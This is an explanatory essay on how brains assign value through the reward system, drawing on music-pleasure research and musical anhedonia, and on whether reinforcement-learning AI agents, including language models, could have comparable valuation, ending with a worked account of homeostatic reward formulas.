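# Reward-based valuation in brains, and whether it can be built into AI agents

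## Modelling the world and valuing it

Brains do two jobs that are easily confused. They learn how the world works, well enough to predict what will happen next and act on it, and they assign worth to what they find there. Valuation is the whole process by which things come to matter to an animal and guide what it does. It depends on the reward system, a set of brain circuits that includes the striatum, a region deep in the brain, and the neurons that release the chemical dopamine into it. Engineers already train artificial intelligence (AI) systems with simpler reward signals. It is an open question whether this gives an AI agent anything like valuation, and whether AI agents should have it at all.

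Two people at a concert may hear the melody equally well. Either could hum it on the way home, and both notice when the pianist hits a wrong note. But one gets goosebumps, while the other feels little. The unmoved listener has normal hearing and enjoys food and winning money as much as anyone, so the lack of pleasure is specific to music.

Researchers call this specific musical anhedonia. Craton and McCoy (2025), in *Beyond the Brain Song*, report it in roughly 5% of people tested, while UBneuro's *understanding why music is not rewarding for everyone*, a summary of research at the University of Barcelona's neuroscience institute, gives about 10%. The higher figure counts everyone who scored very low on a questionnaire about musical pleasure, so the gap may be due to the cutoff used.

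Among ordinary listeners, too, hearing music well and enjoying it are only weakly related. For *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* (2025), Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues gave that questionnaire to 9,169 Swedish twins, about 4,000 of whom had also taken tests of melody, pitch and rhythm. The correlation between test scores and enjoyment was 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, so skill at hearing music accounts for less than 4% of the differences in enjoyment.

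### Zatorre's distinction

Robert Zatorre, a neuroscientist at McGill University who studies music, explains cases like the two listeners by distinguishing two brain systems. One is a "higher-level perceptual/motor/cognitive system", and the other is the subcortical reward system, which lies beneath the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In *A passion through the ages*, McGill's profile of him, Zatorre describes the two as "independent but interconnected". He attributes musical pleasure to the exchange between them.

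*From Perception to Pleasure* (Zatorre and Salimpoor, 2014) describes how the auditory cortex and the reward system interact when people listen to music. The auditory cortex picks out pitches and durations and assembles them into patterns. Because sound doesn't persist, loops between the auditory and frontal cortex have to hold earlier notes in working memory while new ones arrive. The listener compares incoming sound with templates from a lifetime of listening, which generate expectations about which note will come next and when. The striatum, part of the reward system, receives dopamine when these expectations are met, and more when the music turns out better than expected. The cortex provides the patterns and expectations, while the sense that the music is worth hearing comes from the cortex's interaction with the reward system.

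The two systems are "independent" in that one can work normally while the other, or the link between them, does not. The brain doesn't divide neatly into modelling areas and valuing areas, though. In Zatorre and Salimpoor's account, the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, takes part in making predictions, and areas of the frontal cortex help to assign reward value and keep track of it. For anyone hoping to copy the arrangement in a machine, independence is therefore a claim about two jobs that can fail separately, not about where in the brain each is done.

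The perceptual, motor and cognitive system learns roughly what AI researchers call a world model. A world model is what a brain or agent has learned about how the world is and how it responds to actions. Neuroscientists use the term too, and Mathis (2024) writes of animals learning and adapting their world models. Zatorre's system matches this only roughly because it also produces actions, such as moving a cellist's fingers, but the match is close when someone is sitting still and listening. Craton and McCoy, reviewing Zatorre's book, describe an internal model, built from past listening, of how likely each musical event is.

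Zatorre's distinction concerns human brains, mostly while they listen to music. Zatorre and Salimpoor suggest that it may extend to other aesthetic pleasures, such as looking at art. Applying it to machines is a much larger step and needs separate arguments.

### Reward, value and two kinds of prediction error

A reward is a signal of how good or bad the present moment is, which shapes later behaviour. Zatorre and Salimpoor use the word slightly differently, to mean something that produces pleasure, which makes an animal repeat whatever led to it. The difference hardly matters for a rat, but it matters a good deal for a computer program, because a number can shape what the program does next without anyone supposing that the program enjoys it. Even in brains, the signal and the pleasure may be separate. Craton and McCoy report that Zatorre interprets the evidence as linking dopamine mainly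 to wanting and anticipation, while another family of chemicals, the opioid peptides, may govern liking. Here, "reward" means the signal, because that is what an engineer can copy.

The value of a situation or an action is the reward an agent expects to follow from it. For example, drinking is rewarding to a thirsty person. The kitchen tap has value to that person because going to it leads to drinking, even though seeing the tap doesn't relieve thirst.

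Primary rewards need no learning. Evolution made food and water primary rewards for animals, and a programmer can give an artificial agent a primary reward by writing it into the code. Money is a secondary reward. It has no worth in itself, but as Zatorre and Salimpoor point out, having some of it predicts success in human societies, and people learn to find it highly reinforcing. Music is harder to classify, since it can't be eaten and listeners generally pay for it. Zatorre and Salimpoor quote Darwin, who ranked the human capacity for music among the most mysterious that people have because it seemed to be of no direct use. Music is a good test case largely because no obvious bodily need explains the pleasure, so the explanation has to lie in how the listener's brain processes the sound.

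Modelling and valuing both depend on prediction, which is one reason people confuse them. A sensory prediction error is the difference between what a brain expected to happen and what happened, while a reward prediction error is the difference between how good it expected things to be and how good they were.

Zatorre gives an example in *Music in the mind*, an interview published by the Heineken Prizes, the foundation that gave him its prize for cognitive science in 2020. If a thirsty rat repeatedly gets water after a flash of light, its reward system begins to respond to the flash itself. If the water then has sugar in it, the reward system responds more strongly, because the drink is better than the rat had come to expect. Suppose plain water is worth 5 on some scale and sugared water 8. A rat expecting plain water has a reward prediction error of plus 3 when it tastes the sugar, zero when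 it gets the usual drink, and minus 5 when nothing comes. Now suppose the usual water comes from a spout on the left instead of the right. The rat has a sensory prediction error because the location is unexpected, but its reward prediction error is zero because the drink is as good as before. A reward prediction error shows whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, which a sensory prediction error does not.

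In music, modelling and valuing interact. An unexpected chord produces a sensory prediction error in both people at the concert, but only one of them enjoys it. Zatorre proposes that small departures from a well-learned pattern excite the reward system. That would explain why adults tire of nursery songs, which don't surprise them, and why even willing listeners can fail to follow music from an unfamiliar tradition. Zatorre recalls that colleagues once took him to a concert in India. When he politely told them it had been very nice, they apologised for the musician's many mistakes, none of which he had noticed. There was presumably nothing wrong with his reward system, but he had no model of the music for it to work with. The unmoved listener at the first concert has the opposite problem, because that listener can model the music but gets no pleasure from it.

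### Where reward comes from

Animals get reward from at least three sources: bodily needs, curiosity and social life. Thirst, for example, shows that the value of a thing depends partly on the animal's state. Curiosity makes finding something out rewarding even when the knowledge has no use. Social rewards include affection and company. Zatorre and Salimpoor list caring for offspring, along with eating and sex, among the behaviours that the old reward circuits reinforce in animals.

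Music draws on more than one of these. The questionnaire that Bignardi and colleagues used divides musical enjoyment into five facets: the urge to seek out new music (which looks a lot like curiosity), the pleasure of bonding with people through it, emotional reactions, mood regulation, and the pleasure of moving to a beat. The twin data suggest that partly different genes influence the different facets, which is some reason to doubt that enjoyment is a single quantity. A designer who wanted to give an agent "a reward system" would do well to ask early which rewards it should contain.

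### How AI systems learn from reward

The standard way to train a program by reward is reinforcement learning. The program, or agent, observes its situation and chooses an action. The action changes its surroundings, and the agent receives a number, the reward. It then becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward than expected and less likely to repeat those that brought less. This cycle often runs millions of times. The goal is the largest total reward over time, so the agent uses estimates of value to learn when an unrewarding step is worth taking for what it leads to. It must also try actions that do not currently look best, in case one of them is better. Usually the designer writes the rule that turns events into reward, and the agent learns the rest. Some agents also learn a world model and use it to plan, while others learn directly which actions bring the most reward.

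Training a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, starts with prediction rather than reward. Developers collect a very large amount of text, split it into words and fragments of words, and have a neural network predict each piece from the pieces before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it would have given the actual next pieces a slightly higher probability. The error that drives this learning is a sensory prediction error, with text as the only sensory input. It measures only how well the network predicted the text, not whether what the text says is good or bad. Reward usually comes later. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers, then switch to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question, each answer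 is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second network that has learned to imitate human judgements of which answer is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. Developers can train language-model agents, which act in several steps by running code or using websites, in much the same way, with a reward for finishing the task.

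That adjustment might count as a valuation system on a loose reading of the definition. It uses a reward signal to shape later behaviour, and the finished model favours some answers over others very consistently.

There are several reasons to doubt the loose reading. The score is part of the training setup, and when someone later uses the model, its weights normally stay fixed and it receives no reward. The score also doesn't depend on any need of the model's. A rat loses interest in water as soon as it has drunk enough, but standard training gives a language model nothing like thirst that could rise and fall. Finally, the reward adjusts the same weights that learned to predict text, so the model has no obvious counterpart to a reward system that could fail while the world model kept working.

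I do not think any of this settles the matter. The last point is the weakest, because even the brain does not clearly separate modelling the world from valuing it.

A network trained with reward for a long time may have formed internal estimates of how well things are going, and those estimates could keep guiding its behaviour after training ends. Experiments are needed to determine whether any model contains them.

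*music taste is also a next token prediction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the sceptical side. It borrows a theory of musical expectation whose stages are imagination, tension, prediction, reaction and appraisal, and accepts that language models have the early stages. It argues that they lack a developed capacity to react and appraise, so a surprising prompt produces the most probable guess and no curiosity. People can test this claim by looking at behaviour, and a model that took extra steps to resolve a surprise would count against it.

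If the adjustment falls short of valuation, it remains open whether engineers can build a system that does value things. Animals evolved this ability, and one proposal for how evolution produced it divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from experience, and a steering subsystem, which carries inherited drives such as hunger. An engineer who followed this plan would have to connect a few fixed drives to things that the world model has only just learned to recognise. The plan also assumes that valuing and modelling are separable, and the best evidence for that comes from people who hear music normally but get no pleasure from it.

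## Evidence from music that perception and reward are separate systems

A brain region that becomes active when people enjoy music might be responding to the sound or to the listener's racing heart, rather than valuing the music. To show that valuation is a separate process, researchers need to find cases where enjoyment changes but the sound does not, test whether interfering with the suspected reward system changes enjoyment, and find people who have lost either hearing or enjoyment of music without losing the other. Music researchers have attempted all three since about 2000, and claims that a machine values things should have to meet the same standard.

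### Same music, different pleasure

Blood and Zatorre (2001), in *Intensely pleasurable responses to music correlate with activity in brain regions*, used the same recordings as both the thrilling and the neutral music across the group. Each of the ten volunteers, all students with at least eight years of musical training, brought a classical piece that reliably gave them chills, such as Barber's Adagio for Strings. Each piece also served as the neutral music for a different volunteer, who had rated its emotional intensity at 3 out of 10 or lower.

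A positron emission tomography (PET) scanner measured blood flow in the volunteers' brains as they heard their own piece, the neutral piece, plain noise and silence, three times each. They reported chills in 77% of the scans with their own music and in none of the others. The stronger the chills, the more blood flowed to the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, where the nucleus accumbens lies.

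Chills also came with a faster heartbeat and deeper breathing, so activity in the striatum might only have reflected the body's arousal. Blood and Zatorre tested this and found that blood flow there did not correlate with heart rate, breathing or muscle tension. Its link to chills remained after they statistically removed the effects of all the bodily measures. The link was moderate, with a correlation of 0.49 in the scans with favourite music. However, blood flow can't show which chemical is involved.

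Salimpoor, Zatorre and others (2011) measured dopamine release while people listened to music. They advertised for people who get chills from music and selected eight of the 217 respondents after five rounds of screening. The eight had PET scans with raclopride, a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for receptors, so less of it binds when the brain releases more dopamine. Binding across the striatum was 6 to 9% lower when people listened to their own favourites than when they listened to neutral music, so the favourites had released dopamine.

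PET is too slow to show when dopamine is released, so the same people heard the same music again during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which follows brain activity over seconds. They pressed a button at each chill. In the 15 seconds before a chill, activity rose most in the caudate, in the upper part of the striatum. At the chill, caudate activity dropped while activity in the nucleus accumbens kept climbing. Anticipating a chill and feeling one seem to involve different parts of the reward system.

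Even when the team left out every moment with a chill, activity in the right nucleus accumbens accounted for 67% of the variation in how much pleasure people reported. But this figure comes from eight people chosen for their unusually strong and reliable reactions, so it is a poor guide to ordinary listeners. They also knew their pieces well, so some of the anticipation may have been just memory that the best part was coming.

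Salimpoor, van den Bosch and colleagues (2013), in *Interactions Between the Nucleus Accumbens and Auditory Cortices Predict Music Reward Value*, avoided the memory problem by using music that the listeners had never heard. According to Bushwick, in *New Music Tickles or Bores Brain Region*, 19 people listened in an fMRI scanner and could bid money in an auction for each piece they wanted to hear again. A bid is a better measure than a rating because it costs the listener money.

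Activity in the nucleus accumbens best predicted how much people bid. Zatorre and Salimpoor describe the auditory cortex as highly and equally active for all the music, whether or not the listener wanted it. The coupling between the two regions, meaning how closely their activity rose and fell together, increased with the bid. The study's abstract, reprinted in *Where our brains compute musical reward* (Bownds, 2013), gives a similar result for the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and for part of the frontal cortex. Both became more active when listeners had to judge a piece's worth, but only their coupling with the accumbens predicted the bid.

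Of the scanning studies, this one bears most directly on Zatorre's distinction. Activity in the reward system predicted the price, but the level of activity in the auditory cortex did not. The study has two weaknesses. The coupling between the auditory cortex and the accumbens doesn't show which one drives the other. And fMRI averages over many neurons, so the auditory cortex might still carry information about value in a fine pattern that its overall activity doesn't reveal.

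### Changing the dopamine

The evidence so far is correlational. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), Ferreri and colleagues used drugs to alter dopamine signaling. Each participant came for three sessions and took a different pill each time: levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors; and a lactose placebo. The trial was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which pill was given in each session.

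Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased the pleasure people took in music and their motivation to hear more, while risperidone reduced both. According to the Sant Pau Research Institute, participants were also more willing to spend money on music after levodopa than after risperidone. Because the same people took all three pills, differences between people can't explain the result.

Both drugs reach the whole brain, and risperidone acts on other chemicals besides dopamine. A side effect such as drowsiness could make music less enjoyable, but side effects would less easily explain why one drug raised enjoyment and the other lowered it, so dopamine remains the most likely cause. To show that enjoyment is separate from hearing, researchers would also want evidence that people recognised melodies equally well on both drugs. The result also fits poorly with the idea that dopamine governs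 wanting and opioids govern liking. ICREA, a Catalan research institution, points out that this division comes largely from animal studies of rewards such as food.

If music is a reward in the same sense as food, people should also be able to learn which choices lead to music they like. McGill University's *The unexpected creates reward when listening to music* describes a test of this by Ben Gold, then a doctoral student in Zatorre's laboratory. Twenty volunteers in an fMRI scanner repeatedly chose a colour and then a direction. Each choice had a fixed chance of leading to a pleasant, consonant piece of music and otherwise led to an unpleasant, dissonant one. The volunteers gradually learned which choices were more likely to lead to the pleasant music.

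Gold's team used an algorithm to estimate each volunteer's reward prediction error on every try. These errors correlated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, and the volunteers whose activity matched the errors most closely also learned the most. Colours and directions have nothing to do with music, so the music served as the reward, as juice or money does in other learning experiments. A correlation in a scanner cannot establish that these errors cause musical pleasure, although McGill presents the study as evidence that they do.

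### People who hear music but do not enjoy it

Most of these volunteers had ordinary or unusually strong responses to music. People with specific musical anhedonia are a sharper test.

*Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia* (Mas-Herrero, 2014) describes healthy people who perceived music normally but rated it as giving them little pleasure. They had no depression or general loss of pleasure. Their bodies didn't react to music either, so they probably weren't just underrating their pleasure. When they could win money, their behaviour and bodily reactions were normal.

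Brain scans then suggested that the problem lies in the link between auditory perception and reward. *Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia* (2016) compared three groups of 15 people, divided by their sensitivity to music. According to McGill University, participants rated musical excerpts in real time during the scan. They also played a gambling game for money. In the anhedonic group, the nucleus accumbens responded weakly to music but normally to gambling. Coupling between the right auditory cortex and the ventral striatum was also weaker in this group, and stronger in people who responded to music more than average.

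The weak coupling between the auditory and reward systems could just as easily be a result of not enjoying music as its cause. If both systems work but the link between them is faulty, that would explain the indifference. But the auction study had already shown that coupling rises when ordinary people like what they hear, so people who like hardly any music will show weak coupling whatever the reason for their indifference. Evidence about the physical wiring would help, because nerve fibres don't change from one song to the next.

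*Specific* may also be too strong a word for some cases. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes one person, BW, whose score on the musical pleasure questionnaire was almost six standard deviations below average. On a separate questionnaire about physical pleasures, BW gave the answer indicating no pleasure to 22% of the items unrelated to sound, close to the control group's 17%. For items about sound, BW gave that answer 91% of the time, compared with 20% for the control group. BW seems to have lost pleasure in sounds generally, not only music.

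*The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged* reports that other people with musical anhedonia still feel a pleasant urge to move to a beat. Earlier scans from the same laboratory linked ratings of pleasure to the nucleus accumbens, and linked ratings of the urge to move with brain areas involved in movement, including the caudate. If that is right, music can produce pleasure by more than one route, and musical anhedonia blocks only some of them.

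The newest review by Mas-Herrero, Zatorre and Josep Marco-Pallarés, *Understanding individual differences to specific rewards through music* (2026), builds a general model on these findings. It proposes that enjoyment depends both on how well the reward circuit works and on how well it communicates with the system that perceives the thing in question. A weak circuit would dull every pleasure, while a weak connection to one perceptual system would dull only the pleasure that depends on it. Most research assumes instead that each person has a single overall sensitivity to reward.

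UBneuro says the model might explain why some otherwise healthy people are unusually indifferent or responsive to food, company or art. So far this is an extrapolation from musical anhedonia, the one case that researchers have studied closely. Finding a group of people who see paintings normally and enjoy money and music, but get nothing from visual art, would strongly support the model, particularly if their visual areas turned out to be poorly coupled with the striatum. Researchers also don't know whether musical anhedonia lasts for life. Twin studies suggest that genes account for more than half of the variation in how much people enjoy music, but that leaves plenty of room for change.

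### People who enjoy music they hear poorly

Musical anhedonia alone doesn't prove that enjoyment and perception are separate. Enjoying music may require a better mental model of it than passing a hearing test does. Someone could pass every test of melody and rhythm and still miss the subtleties that make music worth hearing. Enjoyment would then be the last stage of perception, and the first to fail when perception was slightly impaired.

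To rule this out, researchers need the opposite case, in which people perceive music poorly but still enjoy it. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite cases a double dissociation. The natural candidates are people with congenital amusia, who have lifelong difficulty perceiving fine differences in pitch and the shape of melodies, despite having normal hearing and growing up with music.

Some people with amusia enjoy music. *Preserved appreciation of aesthetic elements of speech and music prosody* describes one such person and reviews a questionnaire study of a larger group. As a group, they appreciated music less than other people did, and most reported little emotional involvement, but some had profiles like those of the control group. In *Influence of Background Musical Emotions on Attention in Congenital Amusia*, people with amusia did a visual attention task while music played,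 and pleasant, arousing music affected them as it did other people. They also sorted pieces by emotion about as accurately as others, though the emotions seemed less intense to them.

It isn't clear what these people enjoy, however. *Sensitivity to musical emotion is influenced by tonal structure in congenital amusia* cites evidence that they can tell consonant from dissonant chords by roughness, the harsh beating that arises when notes of nearly the same frequency sound together. Studies disagree on whether they prefer consonant chords. *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition* describes one study that found no dislike of dissonant chords in amusia and a later one that found a small but reliable preference for consonance, driven by roughness. A person who can't follow a tune may still perceive roughness, a beat or the sound of a cello. If those are what the person enjoys,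 they perceive less of the music than other listeners but enjoy what they perceive, so their enjoyment isn't separate from their perception.

Amusia may also involve more than poor perception of pitch. In *Impaired socio-emotional processing in a developmental music disorder*, Lima, Brancatisano and colleagues (2016) asked 13 adults with amusia and 11 without it to judge emotions in speech, in sounds such as crying, and in silent faces. The amusic group did worse on all three, and by similar amounts for voices and faces, even though the faces involved no sound. *Altered functional connectivity during speech perception in congenital amusia* reports weaker coupling between areas of the frontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens in amusic people. So poor pitch perception may not be the reason when someone with amusia doesn't care for music.

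The evidence for the double dissociation is stronger on one side than the other. Group studies using bodily measures and brain scans have documented musical anhedonia well, while the evidence for enjoyment in amusia comes from a minority of cases and relies heavily on questionnaires. Bignardi and colleagues fill part of the gap with their finding that musical skill and enjoyment are only weakly correlated in Swedish twins. People who perceive music poorly but love it must therefore be nearly as common as they would be if skill and enjoyment were unrelated. Imprecise tests would make the correlation look weaker than it is, but probably not by enough for enjoyment to be merely a by-product of perceiving music well.

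On present evidence, how well people perceive music does not determine how much they enjoy it, which is all the double dissociation requires. The two systems are unlikely to be completely separate, because perception gives the reward system something to value.

### Two errors that look alike

One can accept that people vary in these ways and still dispute what the scans measure. Hansen, Dietz and Vuust (2017), in *Predictions and the brain*, criticize music researchers for conflating sensory and reward prediction errors. They argue that predicting the next chord is different from predicting how much the listener will like it.

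Hansen and colleagues respond to an earlier article by Salimpoor, Zatorre and others, which held that new sounds produce a positive prediction error when they are better than expected. Hansen and colleagues question what "better" could mean here. A listener's expectations are mostly about which notes will come, and a note can be more or less surprising without being better or worse than the one expected. Saying that music pleases because it is better than expected also doesn't explain how a pattern of notes came to be good in the first place.

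They show that at least one familiar fact can be explained without reward prediction error. People tend to like a piece more over the first several hearings and then tire of it. On the first hearing, a listener has only vague expectations, so wrong guesses are frequent but carry little weight. As the listener learns the piece, the expectations become more definite, and wrong guesses carry more weight but eventually become rare. Suppose a listener makes ten wrong guesses with a weight of 0.1 on the first hearing, five with a weight of 0.8 on the tenth, and an average of half a wrong guess with a weight of 1 on the hundredth. The totals are 1, 4 and 0.5, so the effect rises and then falls, even though the calculation includes no measure of how good the music is.

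The objection is a good one, and it applies to much of the evidence, because surprise and pleasure are hard to separate in ordinary music. *The musical brain, volume II* (Fritz, Belfi and colleagues, 2024), an editorial that Zatorre co-wrote, says that listeners tend to like passages that confirm an uncertain guess and passages that contradict a confident one. A brain area that responds to such passages could be tracking surprise, certainty, pleasure or some mixture. In *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness*, 40 volunteers listened to pieces by Glass, Mussorgsky and Ligeti. The accumbens response to surprising moments was related to how pleasant people found the music. Surprise alone therefore does not explain the response, but it is still unclear which of the two errors the accumbens computes.

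Gold's experiment does better because its design separates reward prediction errors from surprise. Suppose pleasant music is worth 1 and unpleasant music 0. If a volunteer picks an option that brings pleasant music 80% of the time and hears unpleasant music, the reward prediction error is minus 0.8. If the volunteer picks an option that brings pleasant music only 20% of the time and hears pleasant music, the error is plus 0.8. Both outcomes had a 20% chance, so they were equally surprising. A region that registered only surprise would respond the same way to both, while a region that tracked reward prediction errors would respond in opposite ways. Gold's team found that accumbens activity followed the reward prediction errors.

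This answers the charge of confusion for that task. But music was the reward there, as sugared water is for a rat, and the volunteers already found consonant music pleasant. The experiment doesn't show that the chords within a piece please people by being better than expected, so Hansen and colleagues' objection on that point remains unanswered.

### Whether valuing is a form of predicting

Some theorists go further and deny that the brain needs a separate notion of reward. In 1980 the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that "preferences need no inferences", meaning that people like or dislike things before working out what they are. *Preferences need inferences* (Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors, 2021) takes the opposite view, based on predictive processing, the theory that the brain does everything by reducing prediction errors.

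The brain can reduce such an error by changing its prediction, as in perception and learning, or by acting to make the world fit the prediction. For example, a person caught in the rain expects to be warm so firmly that the mismatch leads them to put on a coat rather than to start expecting to be cold. On this theory, wanting something means holding a stubborn expectation of it. Evolution supplied the most basic of these expectations, such as a certain level of blood sugar, and people learn others, partly by observing their own behavior. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite experiments in which people came to prefer things they had chosen, even when the experimenter had secretly rigged the choice.

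On this account, pleasure comes from reducing errors faster than expected. Music that slowly becomes clear gives pleasure, but a blank wall doesn't, because there are no errors to reduce, and noise doesn't, because its errors can't be reduced. The account fits the finding that people's liking for something first rises and then falls as they see or hear it repeatedly. The best-known objection to predictive processing is that a creature that tries to avoid prediction errors would stay in a dark room. The reply on this account is that the creature also expects to be fed, and in a dark room that expectation would soon fail.

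Musical anhedonia seems to be evidence against this theory. People with the condition follow melodies as well as other people do, so they presumably resolve musical surprises equally well and, if the theory is right, should enjoy doing so. The theory can be defended in at least two ways. First, hearing tests measure whether people notice a wrong note, not how quickly their errors shrink over a whole piece. Second, the problem may be precision, the theory's term for how much weight the brain gives to an error. Hansen and colleagues suggest that dopamine may signal precision. If so, weak coupling between the auditory cortex and the striatum could mean that musical surprises carry too little weight to be felt.

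The second reply is more interesting because researchers could test it. Precision also controls how much the brain learns from an error, so people with musical anhedonia should be slow to learn the patterns of an unfamiliar style if they give musical surprises too little weight, but should learn them at the normal rate if they lack only the reward.

Most of the existing experiments don't distinguish between the two views. Levodopa might make music more enjoyable by strengthening a reward signal or by raising precision. Even the auction fits both views, since Hansen and colleagues suggest that people may pay more for music that they can predict well. Gold's result is harder to explain on the inference view, because its errors were better or worse than expected, while a sensory prediction error has only a size. But predictive-processing theorists can say that the volunteers persistently expected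 pleasant music, and that accumbens activity reflected how well each outcome met that expectation.

The evidence counts heavily against the simpler idea that a good enough model of the music is sufficient for pleasure, because anhedonic listeners have the model but don't get the pleasure. A predictive-processing theorist who accepts this has to explain the difference by something else, such as precision or stubborn expectations. Whatever it is must be able to fail while ordinary musical prediction still works. That is most of what Zatorre's distinction between perception and reward requires, even if the theorist doesn't call the separate part a reward system.

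The two theories also have similar implications for building an agent. The agent needs a reward signal under one theory, and under the other it needs expectations that it will not revise when the world contradicts them. An agent with a thermometer and a perfect model of the weather could predict how cold it will get, but evolution or a designer would still have to set the temperature it tries to maintain.

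## Defining reward as the reduction of a need

The builder of a reward-driven agent has to decide what counts as reward before the agent can learn from it. A video game provides a score that can serve as the reward, but the natural world provides no score. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox in *Where does value come from?*. An animal receives the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace as a sensation like any other, and has to work out for itself that the sensation is good.

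Homeostasis is the body's regulation of things like temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce drives, which arise when the body departs from the state it needs to be in. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) turned this idea into a formula for reward that any reinforcement learning algorithm can use.

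### The formula

Each need has a level and a set point, the level at which the need is satisfied. The drive D is a single number that measures how far all the needs together are from their set points:

D(H) = (sum over needs of |set point − level|^n)^(1/m)

Here H stands for all the current levels. The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, so too much is as bad as too little. The constants n and m control how much more a large gap matters than a small one. Reward is the fall in drive that an outcome brings:

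reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose n is 2 and m is 1, so that the drive is the sum of the squared gaps. Food and water both have a set point of 10. An agent with food at 4 and water at 8 has gaps of 6 and 2, and a drive of 36 + 4 = 40. A meal worth 3 units raises food to 7 and lowers the drive to 9 + 4 = 13, so the reward is 40 - 13 = 27.

| Food and water before | Outcome | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
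|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | Meal worth 3 | 40 | 13 | 27 |
| 4 and 8 | Drink worth 2 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 9 and 8 | Meal worth 3 | 5 | 8 | −3 |

The same meal gives a reward of 27 to a hungry agent and −3 to one that is nearly full, without a separate rule for fullness. The drink removes the agent's thirst completely but gives a reward of only 4, because squaring gives more weight to larger gaps.

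Several earlier models calculated reward by multiplying the amount of food by the animal's hunger. Under that rule, the last meal in the table would give a reward of 1 × 3 = 3, and a bigger meal would always give more. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, reward rises with meal size up to a point and then falls. Starting from food at 4, a meal of 6 units gives the maximum reward of 36, while a meal of 12 overshoots the ideal level of 10 by so much that it gives none.

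### Why the agent can't profit by starving itself

An agent that finds eating rewarding only when it is hungry still gains nothing by getting hungry on purpose. If its drive starts at D0 and is D1, D2, D3 and so on after each step, the rewards are D0 − D1, D1 − D2, D2 − D3 and so on. In their sum, every drive in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive.

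The agent with food at 4 and water at 8, for instance, could eat 6 units right away, which would lower its drive from 40 to 4 and give a reward of 36. If it first starved until food reached 0, its drive would rise to 104, giving a reward of −64. Eating 10 units would then give a reward of 100, so the total would still be 36.

So the agent gains nothing by starving, but it loses nothing either. A path that brings it close to death earns as much as a safe one, provided both end in the same place. Keramati and Gutkin show that discounting fixes this. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor g, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step the agent has to wait for it. The total becomes

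(D0 − D1) + g(D1 − D2) + g²(D2 − D3) + …

D1 now appears as −D1 + gD1, which is −(1 − g)D1. D2 appears as −gD2 + g²D2, which is −(1 − g)gD2, and the later drives follow the same pattern. For any path that ends at the set points, this gives

total reward = D0 − (1 − g)(D1 + gD2 + g²D3 + …)

The agent can't change D0, so it can increase its total reward only by keeping the later drives low. Maximising reward and keeping needs satisfied are therefore the same goal. With g at 0.9, eating straight away still earns 36, but starving first earns only −64 + 0.9 × 100 = 26.

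Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals discount future rewards because an animal that didn't would have no reason to avoid dangerous detours. But an animal might also discount a later reward simply because it may not live to collect it.

The guarantee depends on using exactly this reward. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus for very tasty food. If the 3-unit meal carries a bonus of 6, the nearly full agent gets a reward of −3 + 6 = 3 and eats it. Their simulated agents ate more and settled above the set point. The bonus also stops the rewards from cancelling, because the agent receives it again with every meal. An agent that could burn off food at will would gain more reward by doing so to make room for the next meal, unless it discounted future rewards heavily. A designer who adds a small extra reward to a homeostatic agent may therefore bring back the problem the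 formula solved.

### What the formula explains in animals

When n > m > 1, the formula reproduces several familiar patterns. Rats work harder for a larger meal, and harder for the same meal when they are hungrier. Animals also tend to prefer a steady supply to a gamble with the same average. In the worked example, a guaranteed meal of 3 units earns a reward of 27, while a coin toss between nothing and 6 units earns 0 or 36, an average of 18.

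The fourth pattern is that needs compete. Hungry animals lose interest in sex, and animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus. The worked example can't produce this pattern because m is 1, so the needs add up and the reward for the drink is 4 however hungry the agent is. If n is 4 and m is 2, the reward is still 4 when the agent has enough food, but only about 0.2 when its food level is 4.

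These matches are modest evidence, since Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of the constants to produce them. Two older experiments that Hull's theory couldn't explain are a better test.

In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. They cooled less each day, and by the eighth day the drop had largely disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to warm up in advance. This is hard to explain if animals only correct departures from the set point, because the rats' temperature was normal when they began to change it. An agent that maximises discounted reward over time will accept a small deviation now to prevent a larger one later. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response, and also overheated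 when the alcohol was withheld.

In the other experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and through a tube into the stomach in the other. Only the first group switched to the yellow key, although both could get the same amount of water from it. Yet how satisfied the animals were depended on the total amount of water they received by either route.

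Keramati and Gutkin explain this by separating the need from the animal's estimate of how an outcome will affect that need. The body's water level depends on what the animal absorbs, but the reward depends on what the brain expects from the drink's taste and feel, so it can come before the drink is absorbed. On this view, saccharin is rewarding because its taste makes the brain overestimate how much it will reduce hunger.

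But taste alone can't explain reward. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), cites an experiment in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. However reward works in animals, an artificial agent that computes reward from an estimate will pursue whatever the estimate rates highly, even when the estimate is wrong.

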